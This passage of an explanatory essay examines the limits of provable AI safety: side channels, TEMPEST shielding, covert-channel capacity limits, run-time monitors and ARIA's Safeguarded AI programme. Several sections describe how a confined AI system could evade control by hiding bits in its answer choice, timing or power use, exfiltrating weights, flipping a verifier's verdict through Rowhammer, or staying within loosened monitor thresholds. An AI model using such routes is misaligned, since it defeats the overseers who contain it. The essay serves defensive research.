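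Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, is more optimistic. The critic from the online discussion had asked whether predicting the few variables in a safety specification is as hard as predicting the world, since arbitrary other variables can influence them. Skalse answered that proving that an AI system will never communicate outside a trusted channel, or never tamper with a certain sensor, might not require a very detailed world model. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the earth's climate, and cryptographers can prove things about a protocol without modelling its users. The critic agreed that specific checks of this kind can improve safety, but said that conventional tools already handle cases like bridge design, and asked what a world model would add.

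How detailed the model of the trusted channel must be depends on what counts as communication. If communication means sending packets through the network card, Skalse is right, and a model of the software and the card may be enough. If it means any effect that somebody outside could read, "outside this trusted channel" covers the power line, the radio spectrum and the temperature of the case. The bridge is an easier case because an earthquake does not search for ways to knock it down, and engineers know that it acts by shaking the foundations.

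In the hardware proofs described earlier, Athalye and colleagues could leave out almost everything about the world around their devices, as Skalse suggests, but they had to model the whole digital circuit.

The proofs about masking do model a physical attacker, but researchers had to correct that model after they found glitches in real circuits. An AI developer who models a device this way should expect to revise the model too.

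Restricting the attacker to digital channels does not make physical quantities irrelevant. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), shows how easily a limit on the attacker's channels is confused with a limit on the physics involved. It defines "pure cyber" operations as those an attacker conducts by sending bits through wires, and concludes that their attack surface is bounded and in principle fully characterisable. A footnote excludes physical side channels. Hertzbleed fits the definition because the attacker only sends messages over a network and times the replies, but it also falls under the exclusion because those timings reveal information about power consumption. A full characterisation of what an attacker can do by sending bits through wires must therefore include the physics of the processor that receives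 them.

ARIA warns in its call that attackers can work in any layer below the verified one, and it expects these lower layers to become easier targets as attackers use AI to search them. It aims to move proofs down from source code to binaries, the instruction set and eventually the hardware design.

Omohundro is confident that known physics is complete enough for such a proof. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover all phenomena of ordinary human experience. His opponents reply that nobody could derive from these theories how water freezes under pressure without having seen ice. Most of the attacks in this field used textbook physics, which supports Omohundro. But people usually discovered them by taking measurements on real devices. Kim and colleagues, for example, documented Rowhammer without being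 certain of its cause.

### Shielding and separate hardware

Governments dealt with physical leaks long before anyone proposed proofs about them. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories noticed that an encryption machine for teleprinters caused spikes on an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory, from which they could read the original message. To convince the US Army of the danger, they recorded signals for an hour from across the street from one of its cipher offices in New York, about 25 metres away, and recovered about three quarters of the text.

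The protections Bell proposed are still in use. A metal enclosure weakens radiated signals, filters on power and data lines stop signals that travel along the wires, and added noise masks the rest. The Army also told commanders to keep strangers out of a zone around their communications centres. The US government later gave the field the code name TEMPEST. Secure installations also separate "red" equipment, which handles unencrypted secrets, from "black" equipment, which handles only encrypted data, so that signals cannot cross between them through a shared cable or power supply.

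TEMPEST standards specify how far away the attacker is assumed to be. NATO's standard has three levels of protection, for an attacker in the next room, about 20 metres away or about 100 metres away. Equipment that meets only the weakest level may leak to somebody in the corridor, so the argument for its security has to include the guards who keep people out of the corridor, although no proof about the equipment covers them.

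Shielding reduces a leak without removing it. Suppose an attacker needs 1,000 measurements to recover a key, and a metal enclosure makes the signal a thousand times weaker while the noise stays the same. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio, so the attacker now needs a million times as many, for a total of one billion. At 1,000 measurements per second, the attack takes 11.6 days instead of one second. This helps a lot if the key changes daily, but only a little if it stays the same for years.

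The same enclosure protects better against unwanted influence, since weakening a disturbance a thousandfold may bring it below what an incubator tolerates. Distance helps a great deal for the same reason. Moving the laboratory's computer off the incubator's housing would remove the path through the aluminium and take less work than modelling it.

Separate hardware removes many paths at once. An AI system that has a computer to itself shares no cache, branch predictor or memory chip with other people's programs, so it cannot use those components to signal to those programs or flip their bits. The verifier should run on a different computer from the AI system and keep approved outputs there until somebody uses them. Otherwise the AI system's computation could alter a verdict through Rowhammer. Separate hardware costs more, since cloud services are cheap partly because many customers share the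 same machines. In its call, ARIA instead asks for proofs that the software that runs AI models isolates customers on shared hardware from one another.

Computers that share no network or power supply can still affect each other. In 2015, researchers at Ben-Gurion University made two computers communicate by heat. One varied its workload, and the other read its own built-in temperature sensors. They exchanged up to 8 bits per hour at distances of up to 40 centimetres. Both computers needed malicious software, so this was a covert channel rather than an accidental leak. A metre of space or a fan would probably have stopped it, but a designer would have to consider heat to know that either was needed.

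### Limits on capacity

If a channel cannot be closed, one can limit its capacity, as Lampson advised. The US Department of Defense turned this advice into a rule in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. For the higher security classes, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each one they found.

| Bandwidth of a covert channel | Guidance in the Orange Book |
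|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | High: as fast as many computer terminals of the time, so it seems wrong to call the system secure |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record use of the channel, wherever possible |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most environments |

The limits reflect what designers could achieve at the time. The Orange Book explains that every system of this kind has some slow channels deep in its design, and that removing them would cost too much. Under these limits, the 27 bits per second that remained on seL4's worst processor after cache colouring would be above the acceptable rate but below the rate considered high.

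Whether a capacity limit is low enough depends on the secret. At 1 bit per second, a 128-bit key leaks in about two minutes, and at 1 bit every 10 seconds, it leaks in about 21 minutes. The weights of an AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, would take about 2,500 years to leak at 100 bits per second. A capacity limit can therefore prevent an AI system from smuggling out a copy of itself, even if the limit is too high to protect a password.

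Capacity is a poor measure of influence because it measures how much information a channel can carry, not the effects of that information, and a single bit can shut down an incubator. To limit influence, the bounds would have to apply to the size of the disturbance, as the energy budget does.

Ammann suggests a limit of this kind for the permitted channel, which the confinement property leaves unrestricted. An AI system could hide a message in its choice among several correct solutions to a problem. If it has to prove that its solution is correct and that no other exists, it can only answer or decline, which gives it at most one bit of influence. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, she would accept an upper bound on the information the choice can contain.

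The bound covers only what the proof describes. An AI system that can deliver the unique answer at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments can convey about 10 more bits through its timing. Holding every answer until a fixed time removes those bits, as padding does for seL4. But the system can also reach the same answer through different calculations that use different amounts of power, which the uniqueness proof does not constrain. The bound also applies to each question separately, so 1,000 questions can yield 1,000 bits.

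Another weakness of measured limits is that they cover only known channels. The Orange Book, for example, asked for the bandwidth of each channel that the developers had identified. Even for known channels, the capacities measured on seL4 depended heavily on the choice of receiver. A negative leakage test rules out only leaks above a certain strength, so reports on such tests would be more useful if they stated the smallest leak the test could have detected.

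### Checks at run time

A monitor can compare the world model's predictions with what happens, and stop the AI system if the two disagree. Skalse gives the example of an AI system that plays chess and a learned model of the rules. If a prediction ever contradicts what happens on the board, the operators can shut the system down or switch it to a safe mode. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA's research programme of that name, includes such checks as an additional layer of defence.

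Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but entirely pointless if one really has a guarantee. On this view, advocates who recommend a monitor are admitting that they don't have a guarantee. The usual reply is that the guarantee was always conditional on the world model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. For example, seL4's integrity proof assumes that the hardware stays within its operating conditions. A thermometer that switches the machine off when it gets too hot checks one of the proof's assumptions, so it does not duplicate the proof.

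This reply succeeds, but only by giving up part of what "guaranteed" suggests. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* proposes restricting a car's AI system with simple, verified code that enforces rules of safe driving. One critic objected that the car could crash even with perfect sensors, for instance if the road is more slippery than the braking calculation assumes. In a comment on the article, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich suggested giving the whole field a more modest name, "provable safety modulo assumptions", and measuring its progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The article's author liked the idea and changed the title.

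Dietterich also doubts that monitors can come with guarantees of their own. To recognise an unfamiliar situation, a monitor needs a representation in which unfamiliar things look different from familiar ones, and he believes that nobody can guarantee such a representation. He concludes that safety in an open world cannot be proved, and recommends that people maintain it after deployment by investigating anomalies and near misses and updating the design. In his view, the biggest threat is often a budget cut or staff turnover in the organisation responsible for this work.

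Omitted variables make monitoring harder, because a monitor can compare only quantities that the model predicts and a sensor measures. In the laboratory, a monitor that checks whether the incubator is running raises the alarm only when the incubator shuts down, which is too late. With the figures used earlier, the housing warms by 1.5 K in about 8.6 minutes. A temperature sensor with its alarm set at 0.5 K would trigger after 2.6 minutes, leaving six minutes to stop the job. However, someone would install that sensor only if they had already thought of heat, in which case they could have included it in the model.

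A broad set of cheap sensors is still worth having, since recording temperature, current and vibration is easier than proving anything about them. An unexplained change in one of these could reveal a path before it does any damage. The monitor also has to be fast enough. Rowhammer can flip a bit within about 7 milliseconds, so a check once a second would miss it. But at 1,000 checks per second, a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm on each check would produce about 86 false alarms a day. Operators will probably loosen the threshold, and an AI system could then use the path as long as it stays within the new limits.

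Monitoring the system does not help against leaks to a passive listener. Someone who records a computer's radio emissions from the next room, for example, changes nothing that a sensor in the computer could measure.

The response to an alarm also matters. Ammann describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a simpler backup controller, where the guarantee applies to the combination. It is enough to show that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover for the next couple of steps, and to hand over control before it leaves that region. This is much easier than proving that the main controller is safe in the long run. But the same world model determines which states count as recoverable, and an omitted variable could affect the backup too. For example, if both controllers run on the same overheated computer, switching to the backup achieves little.

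### The Safeguarded AI programme in late 2026

The largest attempt at the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for is ARIA's programme, which Dalrymple designed. It began in 2024 with a plan close to the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Verified "gatekeepers" would control what AI systems could do in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Success in these areas was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

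ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million competition for a team that would have developed specialised AI systems for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has taken over as director while Dalrymple stays on as an adviser, also says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

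ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme with two parts. The first builds open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Twenty-two of the funded projects are on the underlying theory, whose goals include sound overapproximations of many kinds of system. The second part applies such methods to real software and hardware. ARIA had planned to support three to six teams with £20 million, but chose eight projects and gave them £22 million. These projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is accepting more proposals, and the current round closes on 31 October 2026.

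Under the cybersecurity call, teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one week for an independent team to try to break it, and one week to review what happened. ARIA includes the attack week because a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real attack paths, and the trusted parts of a system may rest on assumptions that fail in use. This is a sensible response to the history of side channels, but an attacking team that looks only for "pure cyber" weaknesses doesn't have to test for physical leaks such as electromagnetic emissions.

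The new plan suits existing methods better, because software has exact rules and the proofs for seL4 show what is possible. It also postpones the question of whether anyone can prove useful things about an AI system's effects on the physical world, about which Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are most sceptical. Some of the earlier work continues. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. Ammann says the programme's later targets include code verified against models of microelectronics, medical devices and industrial control. The programme ends in late 2027, and she leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.
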